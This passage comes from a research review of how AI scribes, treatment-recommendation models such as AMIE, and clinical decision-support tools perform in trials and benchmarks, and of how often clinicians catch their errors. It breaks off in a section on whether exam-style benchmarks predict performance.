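The randomised trials mainly measured the effect on clinicians. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two AI scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or their usual methods for two months from November 2024. Compared with the control group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could have been due to chance.

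Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, Nabla would have cut the writing time for each by about a third. That is close to the 28% saving in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, where a scribe was associated with 73 seconds less writing per patient. That study was not randomised, so its physicians may have chosen to use the scribe for simpler cases.

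The Los Angeles trial gave much less attention to accuracy. Physicians rated how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, and both tools averaged close to "occasionally" on a five-point scale. Physicians also reported one mild adverse event. The ratings cover only the errors that physicians caught, and they don't give an error rate per note.

Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a trial of the Abridge scribe with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin. The researchers gave all of them the tool in three waves, in randomised order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, with no loss of note quality.

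The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on time. Across 7,966 notes, the average score out of 5 was 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, but Afshar and Baumann don't report these scores for notes written without the scribe. A language model appears to have scored the notes.

The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and the human notes scored higher in every case. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

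The recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician reports that two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The scribes performed worst with noise and masks, according to The Hospitalist. The clinicians were also writing for a study, so they probably took more care than they would at the end of a full clinic.

Other comparisons have been closer. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which notes by Abridge, an AI scribe, were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. A hospital would therefore need to test an AI scribe in its own rooms with its own patients, including those whose accents the speech recognition handles poorly.

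Patients' views come mostly from the Wisconsin project, whose researchers interviewed 20 patients. The patients said the notes were more readable and thorough, and that they understood their care plans and next steps better. But the researchers had invited 856 people, so the 20 who took part may have been unusually interested in their notes or in AI. The researchers also didn't test whether patients could say which medicine to stop or when to call for help.

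## How good are treatment recommendations made from a record or a conversation?

Many of the best-known comparisons between models and doctors, such as Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, concern diagnosis. Fewer studies have tested treatment. When Google tested its own system, doctors rated its plans about as highly as those of primary care physicians. In a separate test of many models, most of the severe errors were omissions. None of these studies measured what happens to patients who follow a model's plan.

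### Why a plan is harder to score than a diagnosis

A later scan or operation can often confirm a diagnosis, but nothing comparable confirms a treatment plan, because a patient receives only one plan and nobody sees how the others would have turned out. As Palepu, Liévin and colleagues point out in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), two physicians given the same information about a patient may still make different decisions. The best choice can depend on the patient's kidney function, other medicines and wishes. Recommending very little isn't a safe default for a model, since an untreated illness may get worse.

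Suppose the 74-year-old patient with heart failure sees her specialist six weeks after leaving hospital. She still gets breathless on the stairs, and her knee has hurt since she stopped taking ibuprofen. She takes furosemide, 25 mg of spironolactone and a low dose of bisoprolol, which slows the heart and reduces its workload. Her kidneys filter at less than half the normal rate, and her potassium is slightly high.

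The specialist could reasonably increase her bisoprolol dose or start dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug that also helps in heart failure. If an earlier increase made her dizzy, she may prefer dapagliflozin. Either way, she needs another potassium test within about a week because she is still taking spironolactone. Omitting the test would be harmful, as would adding naproxen for her knee, because naproxen is closely related to ibuprofen and could worsen her heart failure, kidney function and potassium level.

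Two published methods would score these plans very differently. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the treatments a model recommends with those in the patient's record. The score is the number of treatments that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), three physicians rate each plausible action in advance from 1 to 9. A model should recommend actions rated 7 or more and avoid those rated 3 or less, while the value of actions in between is uncertain. An error on an action rated 3 or 7 is mild. An error on one rated 2 or 8 could cause moderate harm and counts eight times as much as a mild error, and an error on one rated 1 or 9 could cause severe harm and counts 24 times as much as a mild error.

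In this example, the physicians rate the blood test 9, naproxen 1 and each heart drug 8. They mark the two heart drugs as alternatives, so either one is enough. According to the record, the specialist chose dapagliflozin and the blood test.

| Model's plan | Weighted F1, as in NOHARM | Overlap with the record, as in ClinicalMC |
|---|---|---|
| Start dapagliflozin, repeat the blood test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
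| Raise bisoprolol, repeat the blood test | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Start dapagliflozin, repeat the blood test, add naproxen | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Start dapagliflozin only | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The overlap method gives its lowest score to the second plan, which is acceptable, and twice that score to the plan with naproxen. The weighted F1 gives both good plans high scores. For the plan with naproxen, precision is 32 ÷ 56, because 24 of its 56 weighted points come from the naproxen, and recall is 32 ÷ 32. As with HealthBench, dangerous advice can still get a respectable score. Wu and colleagues separately report how many cases contained at least one severe error.

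### Severe harm in questions to specialists

Wu and colleagues applied their method to 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to Stanford specialists in 2023 and 2024. They changed details to protect the patients' privacy and added information where a case was unclear. The cases cover ten specialties and 4,249 possible actions.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, involving her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medicines. A patient's preference can decide between two acceptable plans but doesn't justify a dangerous one, and Wu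 and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker of the two.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 31 models. A revised version followed in July 2026:

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with potential severe harm, best to worst system | about 9% to 22% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| The same, if a system recommended nothing | about 29% | 37% |
| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | over 80% |

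The rate for recommending nothing differs between the two columns, but it should be the same if the cases and the scoring are the same, so the columns are not directly comparable. The best system's rate still improved, from about 30% of the rate for recommending nothing to 8%. In the July version, systems that search medical sources before answering outperformed general models.

Every model tested put fewer cases at risk of severe harm than doing nothing would have. But in the December version, the two worst models, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, made more severe errors in total, with about 40 each across the 100 cases, compared with 29 for doing nothing.

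The omission figures may be too high, because Wu and colleagues found that the model judge, which matches each answer to the list of actions, was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A specialist who reads "start dapagliflozin" may order the blood test without a reminder, so the harm rates apply to a reader who treats the answer as complete. They are not estimates of how often patients come to harm. The figures could also miss some omissions. Eight language models drafted the list of possible actions and physicians reviewed it, but a necessary step that none of the models included could still be missing from the list, and no system would lose marks for leaving it out.

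Ten internal medicine physicians, who could use the web but not AI, answered 30 of the cases for the December version. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. A clinic's choice of model therefore matters more than whether AI in general is safer than a doctor.

Other benchmarks only partly predicted safety. In the December version, safety had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. These correlations leave about three-fifths of the variation in safety between models unexplained. MedQA scores did not correlate significantly with safety, but they did correlate with restraint (0.51), meaning the avoidance of actions of uncertain value.

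Having a second model review the first one's answer sometimes reduces harm. In the July version, the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. Teams of models from different companies also did better than a model that reviewed its own work, probably because the models make different mistakes.

### AMIE and the three-visit test

NOHARM gives a model one written question, but a doctor usually has to gather the facts and then adjust the plan as the patient responds. Google built a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its research system for medical conversations, to do both. Palepu and colleagues described it in a March 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the study on 17 June 2026 (Schaekermann, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, 2026).

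According to the preprint, AMIE consists of two agents, both built on Google's Gemini models. One talks to the patient, and the other plans the care:

1. The dialogue agent asks questions by text chat. It keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan, and carries them over from one visit to the next.
2. The planning agent writes up to five search queries and uses them to pick the most relevant clinical guidelines from a collection of 627. The whole collection is about five times too long for the model to read at once.
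3. It reads the selected guidelines, typically about six, together with the patient's details, and drafts four plans.
4. It merges the drafts into one plan and cites a guideline for its recommendations. The researchers aimed for a response time of no more than a minute.
5. The dialogue agent uses the latest plan to guide the rest of the conversation.

Reading several whole guidelines together should help with patients who have more than one illness. For the heart failure patient, advice on heart failure, kidney disease and knee pain would come from different documents, and naproxen is dangerous because the patient has these conditions together.

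Patient actors in Canada and India tested AMIE by playing 100 scenarios, each with three visits by text chat. They played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians, without knowing which was which. New symptoms, test results and responses to treatment came up at the second and third visits. AMIE and the physicians could both consult the guidelines. Specialists then rated the conversations and plans without knowing which were AMIE's.

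| Share of plans rated favourably, AMIE and physicians | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment precise enough | 94% and 67% | 90% and 70% | 91% and 70% |
| Treatment in line with guidelines | 89% and 75% | 91% and 76% | 93% and 81% |

At the first visit, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the physicians' plans. The difference was no longer significant at the two follow-up visits. The physicians were slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at those visits, but that could be due to chance. The preprint concluded that AMIE's plans were no worse overall than the physicians'. Nature Asia (2026) reports the same conclusion for the published version and says the researchers think AMIE needs more work before it is ready for clinical care.

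AMIE's clearest advantage was the precision of its plans. A precise plan includes the antibiotic, the dose and the number of days, while a vague one might be only "prescribe an antibiotic". Precision matters if a patient or a junior colleague has to act on the text, but a precise plan can still include the wrong dose. Some of the physicians' vagueness may have come from the format, because they typed their plans as free text, whereas a hospital's ordering system often fills in the dose and warns about unsuitable drugs.

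The guideline result also somewhat favours AMIE. The scenario writers based each case on two British guidelines, so a good answer was nearly defined as one that followed them. The physicians, who came from North America and India, had to work with a foreign country's guidance. Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than beginners do, sometimes because a guideline doesn't fit the patient. But the test also made some things easier for the physicians, who had less to remember because visits set weeks or months apart took place within days.

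Palepu and colleagues tested knowledge of medicines separately, with 600 multiple-choice questions that pharmacists had checked. On the harder questions, AMIE scored 57.9% with access to drug reference material, while primary care physicians given the relevant drug information scored 47.8%. The researchers had kept questions that Gemini could not answer without looking up the drug, so the scores are lower than they would be for everyday prescribing.

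### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history, suggested possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, mentioned next steps to discuss with the clinician. The clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

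A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen and had to stop it if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the conversation distressed the patient, if AMIE's statements could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No conversation met these criteria. A physician stepped in with a comment three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

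Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Patients also needed a computer, since the study did not allow phones.

AMIE also wrote a full management plan for each patient, but the researchers didn't show it to the patient or the clinician. The absence of safety stops is therefore evidence only about the conversations. Three physicians per case compared AMIE's plan with the clinician's, after a model had put both into the same format. The raters guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, so the blinding worked fairly well.

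Across 98 patients, the ratings showed no significant difference in how appropriate or safe the plans were. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. A study of this size could miss a moderate difference in appropriateness, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the plans were equally appropriate or safe.

The comparison was uneven in other ways. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. They could also read AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before making their own plans, although in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had no chance to. AMIE's questions may therefore have improved some of the clinicians' plans. A fairer test would have given AMIE the examination findings and the record, and withheld its transcript from the clinicians.

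AMIE's results looked better with actors than with patients. At the first simulated visit, its plans were more often appropriate than the physicians'. In the clinic, its plans were no more appropriate than the physicians' and did worse on practicality and cost. The two systems also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using actors. The clinic version ran on newer Gemini 2.5 models without medical fine-tuning and was used mainly to take a history. But the setting may also matter, because a written scenario usually contains the facts needed to solve it. In a clinic, a good plan may depend on what the physical examination shows, which tests are available that week and what the patient can afford. Doctors have little chance to use such knowledge in an evaluation with actors.

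### Treatment decisions from hospital records

Hospital records let researchers test models on real cases without exposing anyone to a model's advice. In an influential early study, Hager and colleagues (2024) tested open models based on Meta's Llama 2 on 2,400 cases. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, the study examined whether models gathered the right information, interpreted laboratory results, followed diagnostic and treatment guidelines, and coped with changes in the order and amount of information. Bokov and colleagues conclude from it that a model that diagnoses accurately may still handle the rest of a patient's care inadequately.

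ClinicalMC extends this kind of test to several stages of an illness. It has 5,804 English cases from published case reports and 1,275 Chinese cases from health records. At each stage, the model recommends tests, assesses the patient and plans treatment, until the patient improves enough to go home. In the main test, the model receives the correct answers to earlier steps, so a wrong diagnosis cannot affect its treatment plan.

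| English cases | Highest model score | Medical student |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 measures | 49.8% (Mixtral 8x22B) | 87.5% |
| Treatment overlap, first stage | 13.2% (GPT-5-mini) | 83.1% |
| Treatment overlap, later stages | 10.1% (Apollo2-7B) | 92.1% |

The text of Hou and colleagues' paper gives Qwen-turbo's 49.68% as the best English average, but the results table shows Mixtral slightly ahead. On the Chinese cases, the best model averaged 48.2% and the student 85.0%.

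These scores probably exaggerate how far models fall behind humans. The human result comes from a single medical student who answered 100 sampled cases. The student's treatment lists overlapped surprisingly closely with those of the treating doctors, given how often doctors disagree about treatment. The models' low scores are easier to explain. Because the score measures overlap with the record, a model loses points for recommending an acceptable alternative, as in the heart failure example, or for adding a long list of reasonable extras.

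The ranking of the models is another reason for doubt, because Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had a higher average than GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. One measure is the share of the tests in the record that a model recommends, with no penalty for recommending unnecessary ones. Apollo2-7B, a small medical model, scored 72.8% on it at the first stage, compared with 28.2% for GPT-5-mini. A model that recommended every test would score very well on this measure, but following its recommendations in a hospital would be expensive and sometimes harmful.

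The benchmark does reveal some real faults. Hou and colleagues examined 200 errors by hand and found unnecessary tests and treatments, wrong diagnoses, faulty reasoning, and failures to notice small but important changes, such as a slight shift in a blood result. Missing such a shift would matter for the heart failure patient, whose potassium could rise a little at each visit. Most of the models tested were small or already old when the study appeared in June 2026, so the scores are little evidence of how the strongest current models perform.

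Results on hospital cases have improved markedly since 2024. MIRA, an agent from Dresden and Heidelberg, works inside a simulated hospital record, where it can order tests and prepare treatment decisions. It can choose from more than 85,000 options, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, which also notes that MIRA and AMIE both run on base models that are already outdated. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was nearly 88% in simulations with real past cases, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians. The developers' announcement, EKFZ for Digital Health's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*, describes its treatment decisions as safe and consistent with guidelines.

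*AI Consilium*, published in October 2026, compared eight more recent model set-ups on 190 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Several copies of a model played different specialists, gave separate opinions and then agreed on a final report. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on every component, including management. Asking for a fixed clinical structure instead of free text helped most with management. But a model graded the reports, and no physicians wrote plans for comparison, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with doctors. Because the cases were published, some may also have been in the models' training data.

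Even perfect hospital records limit an evaluation in ways that newer models and better scoring can't fix. The records contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered. In ClinicalMC, a model that requests any other test, however sensible, receives only the reply that it was not performed. The records also follow the treatment that the patient received. If a model raises the heart failure patient's bisoprolol when her specialist had started dapagliflozin, the next entry still describes her taking dapagliflozin. Hou and colleagues also removed patients who died, so their benchmark contains few examples of treatment that failed completely. Actors can respond to a model's own plan, but only in ways that the scenario's author imagined.

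## Do clinicians who work with the output improve it and catch its errors?

Most of these tools produce drafts or advice that a clinician must approve. This approval step protects patients only if the clinician notices what is wrong. In the studies that measured this, doctors let many errors through and ignored much correct advice.

### What approval can achieve

Suppose a clinic uses a model to draft 1,000 replies to patients. An error appears in 20% of the drafts, and the doctors who review them catch 60% of the faulty ones:

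share sent with an error = share of drafts with an error × share of those that reviewers miss = 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

So 80 patients get a wrong reply. That would be an improvement if 10% of the replies doctors write unaided contained an equally serious error, and a step backwards if only 3% did. The result is sensitive to both numbers:

| Drafts with an error | Share of faulty drafts caught | Replies sent with an error |
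|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% | 13% |
| 20% | 95% | 1% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |

The two numbers probably affect each other. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it tends to grow as the machine becomes more reliable. A doctor who has approved fifty sound drafts in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. In the last row, the drafts are better and the reviewers are careless, but half as many errors go out as in the first row. Better drafts can therefore reduce errors even if they make reviewers less careful, although review then contributes very little.

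Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. This matters most when the model checks their work, because a clinician who dismisses every warning gains nothing from the tool.

### Editing hospital summaries in New York

Small, Austrian and colleagues tested the editing step at NYU Langone Health in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (*JAMA Network Open*, August 2025). They took 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Every patient already had a hospital course summary written by a clinician, and a tool in Epic's record system wrote a second one using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

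Ten resident doctors edited the summaries without knowing who or what had written each one. To imitate a busy ward, the researchers gave them ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit the summary. Residents had to make each summary complete, concise, coherent and free of false statements. Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions blind. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons.

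| | Model's summary | Clinician's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Average length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |
| Share of the text that residents changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters that residents changed | 617 | 782 |
| Comparisons in which this version was freer of false statements | 19 | 52 |

The two versions tied on false statements in the other 129 comparisons, and the difference was slight in 43 of the 52 that favoured the clinician's version. Attending physicians rated the model's edited summaries more complete, but the two versions did not differ significantly overall.

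Whether residents edited the model's drafts less depends on the measure. They changed a smaller percentage of the text, but the model's drafts were longer, so the same amount of editing would change a smaller percentage of them. The difference in the number of characters changed could be due to chance. Light editing can also mean either that the draft was good or that the reader trusted it too much.

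In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Small described the result as a warning that AI can persuade clinicians its output is correct. The study is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the attending physicians rated only the edited versions. The model's drafts may have started with more false statements, and the residents may have removed the same proportion from both kinds of draft. The residents also weren't told which draft came from a model, although they may have guessed. If they did trust the model's drafts too much, it may have been simply because the text was fluent and looked complete.

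Some of the errors arose because the models available at the time could not read all the notes from a stay at once. The tool worked from summaries of summaries instead, and these often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. The researchers acknowledge that the short time limits may have let more errors through, and they did not assess how much harm the errors could do.

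### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Researchers who plant errors in advance know what a reviewer should catch. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with replies to messages that patients send their doctors through an online portal. In their simulation, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 model-written replies, four of which contained a significant error. One had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

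In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians each reviewed AI-generated draft replies, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts and caught about a third (second row of the first table). At least 13 physicians missed each error, 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one physician corrected all four. Since 22% of the drafts were faulty, about 15% of all replies went out with an error, or two to three per physician. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

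No patient was at risk, so the physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work. The simulation also had no group writing replies from scratch, and some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a misleading draft. Still, the two most dangerous errors were failures to recognise an emergency, which a reviewer can't find by checking whether the sentences are true. Similarly, a reply to the heart failure patient's Sunday message could give accurate advice about salt and still miss the emergency.

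Errors are less common when researchers don't plant them. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a 2024 study in which 7% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe if nobody edited them. If doctors also missed two-thirds of those, nearly 5% of all replies would be unsafe when sent.

Clinicians discard most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, but 80% of the messages never received a reply, so much of its output only gave staff more to look through.

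*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same low use in pilots elsewhere, and reports that clinicians needed to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them. These edits don't show that clinicians checked the drafts for errors, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the simulation, in which many faulty drafts were sent unedited. A doctor can shorten a draft or make it warmer without verifying anything in it. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the model drafted 103 words about a patient's elbow and knee pain, and the physician sent 59.

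Careful checking also takes up time that drafts are meant to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply at NYU, which reviewing and editing may offset. Patient Care Online (2026) covered a 2026 Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal conversations, in which a method called TADPOLE reduced the editing that drafts needed by 26%. That reduction does not show whether doctors would catch more or fewer of the remaining errors.

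### Does a clinician with a model decide better than either alone?

Reviewing a model's draft mainly requires clinicians to reject what is wrong, but using its advice also requires them to accept what is right. Several trials have measured the results of giving clinicians such advice.

Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials of GPT-4 with physicians in the United States, one on diagnosis and one on management (treatment and other decisions about a patient's care). *Nature Medicine* published the management trial in 2025, after a preprint titled *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Google's AMIE with heart specialists.

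Two further studies tested AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) was the first. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) was a randomised trial.

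| Study and measure | Clinician alone | Clinician with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis: median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, management: average score | baseline | 6.5 points higher | not beaten by the pair |
| O’Sullivan: assessments with a significant error | 24.3% | 13.1% | not tested |
| Korom: visits with a treatment error | about 57% | about 49% | not tested |
| Agweyu: patients whose treatment failed within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | not tested |

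**Diagnosis and management with GPT-4.** In the diagnostic trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual online resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than those without it (uncertainty interval −4 to 8 points), although the model alone scored far higher than they did. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that nobody tested these explanations. As in the Oxford trial with the public, users did not always give the right answer even when the model could.

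The management trial had 92 physicians and five written cases, scored with rubrics that experts had agreed on beforehand. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored between 2.7 and 10.2 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time, which may have allowed fuller answers. Bokov and colleagues note that physicians using GPT-4 again did not outperform GPT-4 alone. The model therefore helped the physicians, but the trial gives no evidence that they improved its output. However, the written cases gave the model all the facts that the physicians had.

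O'Sullivan and colleagues used real test results from 107 patients referred to a Stanford clinic, most for a suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a group of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE's report and a chat window and the other with neither. Subspecialists then compared the two assessments blind. The assisted assessments had fewer significant errors and left out something important less often (17.8% compared with 37.4%).

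The subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment in 50 cases and the unassisted one in 35, with 22 ties. The study reports this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.02), but its test treats the two percentages as independent, even though each case could count towards only one of them. Comparing 50 with 35 directly gives a P value of about 0.13, so the overall preference could be due to chance. The results for errors and omissions came from a suitable paired test and are stronger.

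The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually spot such errors, but the 6.5% includes only the errors they spotted, so it can't show how many they missed. The error rates in Stanford's discharge pilot have the same weakness. Nobody rated AMIE's own reports against the cardiologists' final assessments, so the trial also can't show whether the cardiologists improved on them.

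### AI Consult in Kenya

At Penda, clinical officers see most patients. They have three years of training and a year's internship, and they often have no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult reads the notes in the background each time the officer finishes a section, such as the history or the diagnosis. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem. For moderate concerns, it shows a yellow bell that the officer may open. A red alert appears as a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge but may then disregard.

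Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda had randomly given the tool to about half the clinicians at 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know about the tool checked a sample of the notes for errors. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues also report that one treatment error was avoided for every 13.9 visits, which implies the rates in the table above. Even with the tool, nearly half the visits had a treatment error.

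The physicians who marked the visits saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. Two physicians marking the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

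Seeing the tool's alerts made little difference to clinicians at first. Penda also ran the tool silently for the control group, and in the first weeks 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed respected colleagues to coach others, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Because the tool got faster at about the time the coaching began, the study can't show how much each contributed.

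The randomised trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues again found better notes in the AI group, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but no significant difference in treatment failure. The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

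A modest benefit is therefore possible but unproven. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child whose illness she noticed only because of the tool: "That child would have just gone home." Cases like this may be too rare to show up in such a trial. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

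The trial offered clinicians no incentives to follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so ignored advice is a plausible reason for the small effect on patients.

The same workforce has also accepted bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version of the tool. They left their notes unchanged afterwards in 62% of cases. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and that advice appeared in the final record in 67 of them (58%).

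Penda's quality team had earlier audited about 100 of the tool's outputs and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, as the later review found, the chance of finding none in 100 would be well below one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers probably defined harm differently.

### Designs meant to help

After the editing study, NYU and Epic linked every fact in a draft to the note it came from. The links make a wrong dose quicker to check, but they can't point reviewers to a blood test the draft left out. Reviewers may also take a link as proof and never open it. Becker's Hospital Review reports that NYU plans a randomised trial in which only some clinicians get the tool. The trial would measure the tool's effect on note quality and time, but testing the effect of the links would require a group that gets the drafts without links.

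Explanations have a poor record of helping clinicians catch AI errors. Bokov and colleagues describe an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In another study they cite, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A source link at least takes clinicians to evidence that the model did not write.

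Another option is to have clinicians form their own opinion before they see the model's, which may make them less easily swayed by it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bokov and colleagues also cite, physicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In neither order were physicians and the AI together clearly better than the AI alone.

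Penda's experience suggests that the timing of the check and the threshold for alerts matter too. Its developers first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that few clinicians there would normally fill, so the developers relaxed the threshold before clinicians learned to dismiss the pop-ups. Even then, requiring clinicians to acknowledge each alert had little effect until coaching and faster software were introduced. Clinicians who had ignored the most alerts improved least, and by the end of the study they were ignoring more alerts again.

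## Do exam-style benchmarks predict performance on these tasks?

Exam scores separate weak models from strong ones fairly well, but they are much less useful for choosing among the strongest models. They also don't show how often a model will get an open-ended task right or whether its users will make good decisions, so each of these questions needs its own evidence.

### What "predict" can mean

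In this invented example, three models take an exam and then do two open-ended tasks:

| Model | Exam score | Acceptable discharge summaries | Acceptable replies to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| B | 92% | 35% | 85% |
| C | 94% | 40% | 90% |

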